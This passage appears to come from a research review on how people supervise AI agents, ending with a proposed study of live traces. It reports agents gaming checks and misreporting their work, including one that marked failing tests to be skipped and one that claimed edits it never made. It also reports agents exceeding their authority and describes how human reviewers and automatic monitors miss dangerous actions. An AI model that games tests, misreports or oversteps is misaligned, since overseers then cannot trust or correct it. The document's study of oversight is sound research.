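Users reported closer supervision in a later survey. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of coding agents in August and September 2026 and kept 203 responses, discarding 380 others as incomplete, duplicate, suspiciously fast or otherwise unusable. Of the 203 users, 57 per cent said that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. This may not contradict the interviews, because someone who looks up every few minutes could truthfully agree with that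 statement and still tell an interviewer that they rarely monitor. The survey also took place a year after the interviews and reached different people. Neither the survey nor the interviews measured how long anyone looked.

### Noticing a problem and failing to fix it

Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey could give more than one reason for stepping in. The most common were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent) and that it had changed more than they had asked (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command.

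People could not always correct such a problem after noticing it. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that an agent given the right context midway "doesn't get back on track", so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Similarly, developers in the ParallelPilot experiment felt better informed about their agents but no better at redirecting them.

Starting a task again is a nuisance but repairs most mistakes in code, whereas a sent email can't be recalled. Anthropic had Claude classify about a million tool calls made through its public API, and estimated that 0.8 per cent were irreversible. Most errors can therefore wait for a review, and live monitoring is most valuable for the roughly one action in 125 that can't be undone. The visual search experiments suggest that people are worst at catching what they see least often, so supervisors may miss errors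 in these rare actions.

### Shortcuts in review

Developers rely heavily on review, and some do it very carefully. One told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they read and approved every line because their coworkers would expect them to know what the code did. Others let the agent work freely on prototypes. The researchers also found four common shortcuts, each of which replaces a hard check with an easier one.

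In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and looked for cases where an agent had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. They drafted categories from 120 hand-picked posts, used a language model to search for missing categories, and then had the model label the whole collection. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, and the final scheme divides these failures into 23 categories. The table pairs each shortcut with a category of failure that could make it fail.

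| Shortcut | Failure that it could miss | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the agreed plan as a record of what the agent did | The agent departs from the plan | 11.5% |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | The agent passes the check without doing what the user wanted | 1.9% |
| Skim the agent's output, reasons and summary | The agent reports something it did not do | 10.3% |
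| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The agent is more certain than it should be | 3.6% |

One Reddit user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked them to be skipped. Another learned that an agent had reported changing all 15 files but had left one unchanged.

The percentages are shares of the complaints, so they do not show how often agents fail. They also leave out ordinary incompetence, such as failing to solve a coding problem, because Mittal and colleagues wanted to study how agents behave when people delegate work to them. The scheme would exclude most of the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, although anyone who trusted the tests missed those too.

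Participants in that experiment nearly always went beyond the supplied tests, whereas several of the interviewed developers treated test results as a substitute for reading the code. Developers at work probably check less than the participants did, because they get no warning like the one in the experiment's instructions and may have written or approved the tests themselves.

### Failures that users never noticed

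Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced agent users. Each person read about five categories of failure, said whether they had experienced them, and rated from 1 to 5 how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. The categories people rated more serious tended to be the ones they thought harder to notice (rank correlation of −0.61).

This result is worrying, but it does not show how often users missed failures. The survey collected opinions about written scenarios, and nobody compared those opinions with what agents had done. People may also have judged some failures to be serious because they seemed hard to notice.

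Surveying users can't fill the gap, because people can report only the failures they know about. In the survey, 13 of 16 people reported experiencing an agent that flattered them or apologised too much, while only 1 of 14 reported one that exposed private information. Agents may seldom leak information, or they may leak it without anyone finding out. Across all 23 categories, people reported more experience of the failures they considered easier to notice, as one would expect if they had missed many of the others.

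People also forget mistakes they noticed at the time, so a survey that only asked users to list their agents' mistakes would miss many. When the researchers asked people to describe a failure before showing them any examples, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one.

### A laboratory that checks the method

Experts who check an agent's work closely can find failures that an ordinary user would miss. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine scientific tasks. (Passi also worked on the developer interviews and on *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, so these sources are not fully independent.) The laboratory's researchers let each agent finish and then examine its output and logs, rather than watching it continuously.

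In one task, an agent had to work out how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

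In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, by contrast, people accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. Expertise probably explains much of the difference. The biologists knew the analysis needed a separate average for each fly, so they could notice that this step was missing. Someone who checks only whether the agent's steps seem sensible isn't looking for any specific step.

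Passi and Singh argue that live displays should show a few telling signs instead of every action. Their example is classifying a fly's leg movements. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate as the fly walks. If the two lines do not alternate, an expert can see at a glance that something has already gone wrong.

The same task shows the limits of such a sign. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot would still look plausible. A good sign can expose a large error quickly but may give false reassurance about a small one. Passi and Singh did not measure how many errors the plot helped anyone catch, and the researcher was explaining how to check an analysis, not supervising an agent live.

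### Demanding supervision and poorly understood code

Developers do not always understand the work they approve as well as the biologists did. In Wu and colleagues' survey, half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. Although 83 per cent said that agents reduced their workload, 63 per cent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

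Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work agreed more strongly that they approved such code (ρ = 0.24), as did those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding (ρ = 0.22). Here ρ is a rank correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match exactly. Both relationships are weak, each accounting for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the rankings.

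They are also only correlations. Demanding supervision may lead people to approve code without understanding it, as the research on complacency suggests. But approving such code could also make supervision more demanding, since an agent must be harder to monitor if its supervisor never understood the code it is building on. Pressure at work could also cause both, and developers who approved such code felt more pressure to keep up with others.

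The other eight supervision activities had no significant relationship with approving poorly understood code. These included reviewing code they had not written, which developers most often rated as highly demanding. If mental strain in general made people approve poorly understood code, this activity would probably show a relationship too. Divided attention may matter more than strain, but the survey isn't enough to tell.

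### Why interruption rates are not detection rates

Usage logs don't rely on people to remember or report what they did. Anthropic's February 2026 figures show that people trusted Claude Code more and also interrupted it more as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. New users interrupted it in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent.

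Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for moments when they need to step in. This is plausible, and it fits Wu and colleagues' finding that 57 per cent of developers said they did this. But the figures do not measure how well users catch errors. Logs record interruptions, but calculating a detection rate also requires the number of errors users missed, which nobody knows.

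Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 of them, and in 32 per cent the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. Other users stopped the agent because it was slow or excessive (17 per cent), they had all the help they needed (7 per cent), or they wanted to do the next step themselves (7 per cent).

If experienced users interrupt 90 of every 1,000 turns, and 29 of those interruptions each correct a different error, the detection rate could still be almost anything, because it also depends on how many errors the users missed.

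| Errors per 1,000 turns | Errors caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 29 | 73% |
| 100 | 29 | 29% |
| 300 | 29 | 10% |

People can interrupt agents more often without getting better at supervising them. If corrections make up the same share of interruptions in both groups, newcomers make about 16 corrections per 1,000 turns and experienced users about 29. Suppose the newcomers' agents make 40 errors in those turns, while the experienced users' agents make 100 because their tasks are harder. The newcomers would then catch 40 per cent of errors and the experienced users 29 per cent, despite interrupting almost twice as often.

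The change in approval habits distorts the comparison too. A newcomer who sees a bad command in a permission request can refuse it, and may then have no reason to interrupt. An experienced user who has switched off the requests has to interrupt to stop the same command.

Claude Code has also changed since Anthropic collected these figures. At the time, it asked users to approve each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, new sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code now start in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user.

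### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) presents the feature as a response to approval fatigue, in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving. It reports that users approved 93 per cent of requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most requests are presumably harmless and deserve approval. To find out whether people are reading the requests, someone has to plant one that they should refuse.

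Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, while the automatic check caught 89 per cent of the dangerous commands.

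*Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), also reports that the check stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, and that the testers stopped 6 that the check had let through. The remaining counts can be calculated from the totals.

| | Check caught it | Check missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

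The check alone caught 937 commands, and combining it with the human reviewer would have caught 943, so the reviewer added almost nothing, at least for obviously dangerous commands.

Testers caught about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after more than 50 requests. Approval fatigue would produce this drop, but some of it may have another cause, since people who click quickly without reading are likely to reach their fiftieth request sooner.

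Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and the testers had no projects of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. However, they knew they were being evaluated, and the command was meant to be obvious. The programmer Simon Willison accepted the main conclusion. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), he said that confirmation fatigue is real, but pointed out that the check still missed 11 per cent of the commands and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

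The published results do not include how often testers refused harmless requests, which is needed to calculate their sensitivity (d′). In ordinary use, people refuse 3 per cent of requests, according to the Wallstreetcn article. If the testers refused harmless requests at about that rate, their d′ was roughly 0.8 and their criterion 1.5, which would mean they were poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones and very reluctant to refuse either. This estimate is rough because it combines data from two different groups of people.

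Users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of single actions. They may read plans more carefully, which would fit with interviews in which developers said they put effort into planning. But plans may also need changing more often, so a rejection rate, like an interruption rate, doesn't show by itself how carefully users check an agent's work.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64 per cent of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The figure was 70 per cent among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43 per cent among those who did not, and a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much developers used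 agents. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can be sensible, but this result gives little reason to think that warning people about the dangers will make them read the requests.

Tang and colleagues' experiment on manipulative websites seems to conflict with this, because requests for confirmation did get people's attention. The number of requests may explain the difference. Operator asked only occasionally, whereas Claude Code's manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. A traveller whose agent asks only about the payment will probably read that request, but one who has already approved forty clicks may approve the payment without reading it.

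## Designing a study of live traces

To find out how many errors supervisors would catch without a trace, researchers would have to randomly assign people to supervise the same runs with different displays. The protocol below does this with everyday browsing tasks, such as booking a room or filling in a form, because most adults can judge the results without special training.

The closest precedent tested permissions rather than traces. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. (A different Yan led the team that built the branching trace diagram.) Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 60 per cent of these. Those who first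 wrote standing rules blocked only 40 per cent, mainly because their rules usually told the agent to ask, and they then approved the action.

Everyone in that experiment faced the same actions, which made the comparison fair. But the software prompted people for most of the decisions, so they rarely had to notice a problem on their own. A study of live traces must require supervisors to notice problems unprompted.

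### Three displays for the same work

The protocol has three groups. Everyone can see the original request, pause or stop the agent, and use a browser to check the finished work.

| Group | During the run | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Result only | A clock and the words "Agent working" | The finished work |
| Summary | One sentence after each stage, such as "Chose a room" | The finished work and the sentences |
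| Live trace | The plan, each action with the agent's stated reason, and the browser | The finished work and the whole trace |

People in the result-only group can stop a run, but they have no evidence to act on. If they stop 3 per cent of runs anyway, people in the other groups may also stop about 3 per cent out of nerves or impatience.

The agent should write the summary sentences itself, as commercial agents do, although its summary may leave out the error. Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users before building their diagram. These users questioned agents' own summaries because the summaries often describe actions without evidence that they happened. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* treats what a summary contains as a question that comes before how readers use it. Researchers should therefore record, for every error, whether each display contains evidence of it.

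A summary could also work better than the full trace because it is easier to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), 100 people rated four types of reasoning trace, with 25 people per type. They rated a model's raw reasoning as more demanding and frustrating than the other types, and summaries of it as easier to interpret. But these were only ratings, and a trace that is easier to read may not help anyone find a mistake.

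### Replaying recorded runs

The researchers should record each run once and replay it to every supervisor at its original speed, including the waits, because an agent working live would make different mistakes for different people. The pause button freezes the replay and the stop button ends the task. A supervisor who stops a run then clicks on the step that seemed wrong and explains why in a sentence. A supervisor who doesn't stop it accepts or rejects the finished work and explains any rejection in the same way. Each task therefore ends in one verdict, which makes hits and false alarms easy to count.

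A nervous supervisor may stop a run before its error appears. The main analysis should count that error as missed, because the display may have caused the early stop. A second analysis can leave such cases out to check whether they change the result.

Supervisors watching a replay can't question or redirect the agent, so the study can't show whether they would have corrected the error. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists five things that tests of oversight should measure: detection, the quality of the intervention, time, cognitive load and how well the task recovers. A replay can't measure recovery, and it can measure the quality of an intervention only by whether the supervisor picks the right step and reason. Supervisors also know that no real money is at stake, so they may be less careful than they would be with their own.

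A replay also can't show whether a display changes the agent's behaviour. Chen and colleagues compared oversight strategies on live websites and found that changes in the agent's behaviour were the more reliable effect.

Another option is to have a person play the agent. A researcher did this for 20 participants in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, acting out normal, error-prone and risky runs. A person can respond to corrections, but can't repeat a performance identically 200 times and may unintentionally hint that an error is coming.

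A follow-up study could measure some of what the replay misses. Yan and colleagues' tool lets a user restart a coding agent from an earlier step without losing the work before it. With test websites that can return to a saved state, researchers could give a live agent the stopped run and the supervisor's correction, then see how the task turns out.

### Errors for each level of awareness

The study needs 24 tasks, each recorded in a correct version and a version with one error. The errors cover the three levels of situation awareness, and half are reversible.

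| What the supervisor must do | Reversible error | Irreversible error |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: see it | Puts a dentist's appointment on the wrong day in the calendar | Emails a private document to the wrong Anna |
| Level 2: understand it | Saves sweets containing gelatine to a vegetarian's shopping basket | Pays for a "Saver" room when the user wanted a refundable one |
| Level 3: foresee it | Plans to sort a guest list, then paste in table numbers that follow the old order | Plans to cancel a phone contract before moving the number to a new one |

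In the Level 3 runs, every step is correct until the harmful one, and only the plan gives advance warning. Once the agent has sorted the guest list, someone could find the mistake by checking a few names.

Every error should also be one that a careful checker could find in the finished work. Otherwise the result-only group would score zero by design. This rule excludes mistakes like the one in the fruit-fly analysis, where a faulty method gave an acceptable answer. A trace might be especially valuable for catching such mistakes, but they need a separate study.

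The correct version of each run should look as much like the faulty one as possible. In the hotel task, the agent could choose a "Member" rate that sounds restrictive but is refundable. Some correct runs should include harmless detours, so that supervisors can't succeed by stopping every run that looks odd.

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 people solutions to short problems, with the model's reasoning laid out in six formats. They used only the 27 of 140 problems that the model solved correctly in all six formats, and planted single errors in copies of some solutions. People preferred formats with plans or subproblems but were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. The formats they preferred also led to more false alarms on correct solutions, which a study with only faulty solutions would have missed.

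### Natural and artificial errors

Agents' natural errors are the obvious material for a study, but serious ones are hard to collect. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) sorted the misaligned actions of computer-using agents into three categories: following malicious instructions on the screen, causing harm by mistake, and doing something harmless but irrelevant. In the runs they collected from existing tests, they found only 158 actions in the last two categories, about a sixth of them harmful.

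The researchers created more runs with mistakes by editing normal ones. For each, a language model picked a plausible mistake from 13 templates, such as deleting a file, and adapted it to the run. An agent then carried out the mistake as a separate task. They spliced its actions into the normal run and replayed everything, so that later screens showed the consequences. In one example, the agent extracts the subtitles from a video, as the user asked, and then deletes the video.

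A language-model detector caught 72.5 per cent of misaligned actions in the artificial runs and 66.5 per cent in the natural ones. This small gap may have little to do with how the errors arose, because the artificial set contained a larger share of harmful actions, which the detector caught more often than irrelevant ones. The result is encouraging for using artificial errors in a study, but people might still find them easier or harder to catch than natural ones.

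The agent's commentary is a bigger problem for a study with human readers, because a supervisor would read the agent's reasons, while the detector used only actions and screens. An agent told to delete a video will say that the user requested the deletion. Researchers would have to rewrite that text, and might make the error too obvious or too well hidden.

Studies of coding agents can also use a method from AgentMonBench, which Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built to test models that monitor agents and describe in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* One of its three parts, SilentSwap, contains 500 small code changes that contradict the written requirements. For example, a program that should accept only exact matches also accepts answers with a similar meaning. Each change has to pass the program's existing tests and fail a new test written to expose it. These checks give researchers firm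 evidence that the error is real and that the usual tests won't reveal it.

SilentSwap puts five changes into each program, far too many for a realistic study of supervisors. It also changes the code without producing a trace of an agent making the mistakes, so someone would have to create one.

Another part of AgentMonBench, FeedbackTrace, has 100 natural decisions from real coding sessions. Sun and colleagues found them by looking for later objections from the user. These cases are realistic, but somebody noticed each one, so a study that used only such cases would probably overestimate how many errors people catch. The remaining part, SpecGAP, deletes requirements from the instructions to see whether a monitor notices the choices this leaves open. Those choices aren't clearly wrong, so they would make poor seeded errors.

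The best compromise is probably to provoke natural errors. Researchers can build a test website on which the agent is likely to go wrong, for instance by putting the cancellation terms behind a link, and record runs until it does. The agent then makes its own mistake and gives its own explanation. If one run in 50 produces a usable error, researchers would have to record and check about 1,200 runs to get 24 errors. If they get too few, they can add spliced errors. They should label the origin of each error and report whether people caught the two kinds at different rates.

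Researchers should also compare their set of errors with the failures users complain about. Mittal and colleagues group these into five types: not following instructions, mismanaging time or resources, exceeding authority, misreporting what was done, and breaking social norms. A set of only wrong dates and prices would leave out most of these.

Three people should independently label every step in the recordings before the study begins. Ning and colleagues' labellers agreed closely, with a score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. They counted an inefficient or exploratory step as acceptable if it was a genuine attempt at the task. If the study uses the same rule, a supervisor who stops the agent at such a step has raised a false alarm.

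### Piloting the errors

Dissanayake and colleagues' pilot did not show how much their silent defects would vary in difficulty, perhaps because it had only six participants. If each participant encountered two silent defects, as in the main study, only about two people tried each defect.

A more useful pilot would have 60 people each review eight faulty runs, so that about 20 people judged each of the 24 errors. Researchers could then replace the errors that almost everyone or almost no one catches, since those would reveal little difference between displays. The pilot would contain too many errors to predict real hit rates, but it would show which errors are harder to catch.

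### Running the sessions

Each person supervises all 24 tasks over two sessions on different days. A task has about 20 steps at ten seconds each, so a session of 12 tasks takes about 40 minutes, plus time for verdicts. Four of the 24 tasks contain an error, two in each session. Six versions of the schedule each use a different set of four faulty runs, so that every error appears equally often in each group.

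One task in six is therefore faulty, or about one step in 120. A good agent would probably still produce fewer faults than this, so the study's hit rates are likely to be somewhat higher than those in ordinary use.

The tasks are also short, which Dhanorkar and colleagues list as a limitation of their own interviews. Running the 12 tasks back to back, like the errands in Yan's simulated day, makes the session feel more like one long job, but it does not test whether people can follow a single plan for hours.

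Participants should have other work to do, such as sorting and answering emails in a second window, since complacency appears mainly when people divide their attention. One possible pay scheme gives one point for each email handled correctly and deducts ten for each missed error and two for each time a participant stops or rejects correct work. With five correct tasks for every faulty one, rejecting everything would lose as many points as accepting everything, so participants have no incentive to be especially eager or reluctant to raise an alarm.

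Skill matters too, as Dissanayake and colleagues found with programmers. Participants in this study don't need to program, but some will know more about refunds and phone contracts than others. A short quiz at recruitment, with unrelated questions mixed in, would let researchers spread high and low scorers evenly across the groups.

The instructions should say that the agent sometimes makes mistakes and that the participant is responsible for the outcome. They should not say how many mistakes there are or what kind. Participants should not see their results until the end of the second session, because feedback may make them look for traps.

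### Consent and debriefing

An ethics board should review the plan, since the researchers will withhold some information from participants. Yan had no access to a board and relied on informed consent alone. The consent form should explain that participants will supervise an AI agent on test websites, that the agent will not make real purchases or send real messages, and what the software will record. It should also say that the researchers will withhold some details until the end. Participants must be able to leave at any time and keep the pay they have earned.

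In the debriefing, the researchers should first ask whether participants suspected anything, because suspicion could explain a high hit rate. They should then explain that the runs were recordings with chosen errors, show each participant the errors they missed, and offer to delete their data. They should also say that they set the proportion of faulty runs themselves, because participants may otherwise leave with a false idea of how reliable agents are.

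### Where to put the probes

Probes can alert people to an error, so the study should measure that effect. Nobody gets probes in the first session, and a random half of each group gets them in the second. The replay freezes for SAGAT probes at eight unpredictable moments, about five minutes apart.

The other half supervises the second session without interruption. If people with probes catch 65 per cent of errors in that session and people without them catch 50 per cent, the probes have changed the catch rate the study is meant to measure. To be safe, the main analysis should leave out the second session of everyone who had probes.

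The result-only group should answer the same questions. Its members see none of the run, so their scores measure how much a person could guess from the request alone.

### Outcomes in order of priority

1. **Errors identified.** The share of seeded errors that people correctly identify by the time they give their verdict. They must pick the right step or part of the result and give a reason that fits.
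2. **Errors stopped in time.** The share of irreversible errors that people identify before the harmful action. The result-only group can succeed here only by luck, so the informative comparison is between the trace and the summary.
3. **False alarms.** The share of correct tasks that people stop or reject, with sensitivity (d′) and criterion.
4. **Cost.** The number of emails handled, and the time spent on pauses and verdicts.
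5. **Awareness.** Probe scores for each level, from the half who had probes.
6. **Confidence.** How sure people are when they accept faulty work, compared with when they accept correct work.

The first outcome is fair to all three groups because every error is visible in the finished work. If researchers put timeliness first, supervisors with the trace would almost automatically do better than those with the result-only display.

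Lim and colleagues had participants choose the type of error from five options, three of which never occurred, to distinguish detection from general suspicion. Asking participants to write their reasons also makes this distinction, without suggesting answers, but two people have to score the reasons without knowing which display the participant used.

### The statistical model

Each seeded error is either identified or not, so the main analysis is a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a yes-or-no outcome:

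log odds of identifying the error = a + b₁ × trace + b₂ × summary + person + task + (task × trace)

The result-only group is the baseline. The number b₁ is the effect of the live trace, and b₂ is the effect of the summary. A rise from 50 to 65 per cent multiplies the odds by 1.86.

The person and task terms are random effects, which makes this a mixed-effects model. They account for differences in how many errors people catch and how easy each error is to catch. Without them, the analysis would treat four answers from one careful person as four independent pieces of evidence. The last term allows the trace's effect to vary from error to error.

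Yan used a similar model with random effects for people and actions. Approval rates differed greatly between actions. Among people who approved every action individually, 88 per cent allowed the agent to call the airport without being asked, but only 21 per cent let it post publicly about the user's trip.

A second model should use all 24 tasks to test whether the gap between the flag rates for faulty and correct work is wider in the trace group. If it isn't, a higher hit rate may only mean that people have become more suspicious.

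The researchers should publish the plan before collecting data. They should test the trace against the result-only display first, and test it against the summary only if the first difference is significant. This order keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5 per cent without a larger sample.

They should also assign every participant at random. Yan did so at first, but then put all later recruits into the group with standing rules to even out the group sizes. The main result held among the 94 people from the first phase, but later recruits can differ from earlier ones in ways that nobody measures.

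### Why awareness scores don't show what caused detection

People who score well on the probes will probably catch more errors, but this correlation would not prove that awareness led them to the errors, because it could have other causes.

Suppose half the participants travel often. They answer 80 per cent of the probes correctly and catch 70 per cent of the errors. The rest answer 50 per cent correctly and catch 40 per cent of the errors. Across the whole sample, higher scores go with better detection. But if scores and detection are unrelated within each half, travel experience would explain the correlation, and a display that raised everyone's scores by ten points might not help anyone catch more errors.

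The influence could also run the other way, because someone who spots the "Saver" rate will look closely at the booking and then do well on questions about it.

If researchers randomly assign who sees the trace, and it raises both awareness and detection, they still can't conclude that greater awareness improved detection, because they didn't randomly assign participants' levels of awareness. The trace might have improved detection in another way, for example by keeping people at their desks.

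Researchers can better test whether understanding helps people catch errors by changing one piece of knowledge at a time. If they show a random half of the trace group the terms and conditions beside each choice, scores on Level 2 probes should rise, and so should detection of Level 2 errors. Detection of wrong dates and badly ordered plans should stay about the same. If people caught more errors of every kind, the extra text probably made them more careful in general. If only the Level 2 results improved, that would be good evidence that understanding matters, though the text might just have drawn people's attention to the right place.

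### How many people the study needs

Suppose people catch 50 per cent of errors without a trace, and researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 65 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The standard formula gives the number of independent errors each group must judge:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 167

One person's judgements of different errors are not independent. The intraclass correlation measures how alike they are, from 0 if they are no more alike than different people's judgements to 1 if they are identical. If each person judges m errors and the correlation is ρ, the required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For four errors and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.3, so each group needs 217 judgements, or 55 people.

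| Hit rate without and with the trace | Independent errors per group | People per group (correlation 0.1) | People per group (correlation 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 126 | 154 |
| 50% and 65% | 167 | 55 | 67 |
| 50% and 70% | 91 | 30 | 37 |

A correlation of 0.1 may be slightly too low. Yan's confidence intervals are wider than they would be if each person's seven decisions were independent, and the extra width implies a correlation of roughly 0.15. Those decisions were about permission requests, so the figure is only a guide for a study of live traces.

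The probes raise the total number of people required from 55 to 70, because half of each group contributes only the two errors from the first session to the main analysis.

Differences between errors may matter more. The formula assumes that the trace helps equally with all of them. Suppose the benefit averages 15 percentage points but varies from error to error with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 24 errors and 70 people per group, the chance of detecting the average benefit falls from 80 per cent to about 68. Getting back to 80 per cent takes about 100 people per group, or 300 in all. With only six errors, no number of people would be enough, because the result would depend too heavily on which six the researchers chose.

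A more realistic error rate would also require a larger sample. If each person's 24 tasks included only one error, each group would need at least 167 people.

Most existing studies are much smaller. Long and colleagues had 16 participants, Dissanayake and colleagues 36, Chen and colleagues 48, and Lim and colleagues 50. Each of Yan's groups had 34 to 44 people, enough to detect a 20-point difference.

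Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study was even smaller, with 12 people. If the correlation was again 0.1, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in errors caught from 50 per cent to about 84 per cent, but would probably have missed a smaller rise. So although people caught the same number of errors with each of its two displays, the study doesn't rule out a useful improvement.

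Using a separate group for each display is worth the extra participants here, because someone who has watched the agent make mistakes in a live trace may know what to look for when they later see only the result. If everyone used both displays, with two errors per display, the study would need about 75 people instead of two groups of 55.

### What different results would mean

Some of the most useful results would be findings of no difference, but researchers have to plan for them. Yan could not conclude that the three permission designs were equally good at letting necessary actions through, because the plan had not specified how small a difference would count as none. For the trace study, researchers might decide in advance that a benefit of less than five percentage points is too small to justify reading the trace. They could then call the trace unhelpful only if the whole confidence interval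 fell below five points, which would require a sample far larger than 300.

The table compares the live trace with the result-only display unless it mentions another group.

| Result | Likely meaning | What to do with the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness and detection both rise, and false alarms do not | The trace gives people evidence they can use | Test it with a live agent that people can redirect |
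| Awareness rises but detection does not | People learn about the run but not about its errors, or they see an error and let it pass | Read their reasons, then show the request beside each action or make stopping easier |
| Detection rises but awareness does not | The trace makes people check the result more carefully, or the probes ask about the wrong things | Revise the probes before changing the display |
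| Level 1 scores rise but Level 2 scores do not | People see what the agent does without understanding it | Add terms, limits and consequences next to the action |
| Hits and false alarms both rise, and sensitivity stays the same | The trace makes people more suspicious | Try a simple warning, which takes less time to read |
| People identify irreversible errors, but too late | The trace works as a record and not as a live warning | Make the agent pause before irreversible actions |
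| The trace and the summary do equally well, and both beat the result alone | The extra detail does not help people find errors | Show the summary and keep the full trace for checking |
| Detection is better only among people who had probes | The questions helped, not the trace | Test occasional questions as a feature of the display |
| Detection stays the same and people handle fewer emails | The trace takes attention and gives nothing back | Hide it by default and improve the final review |
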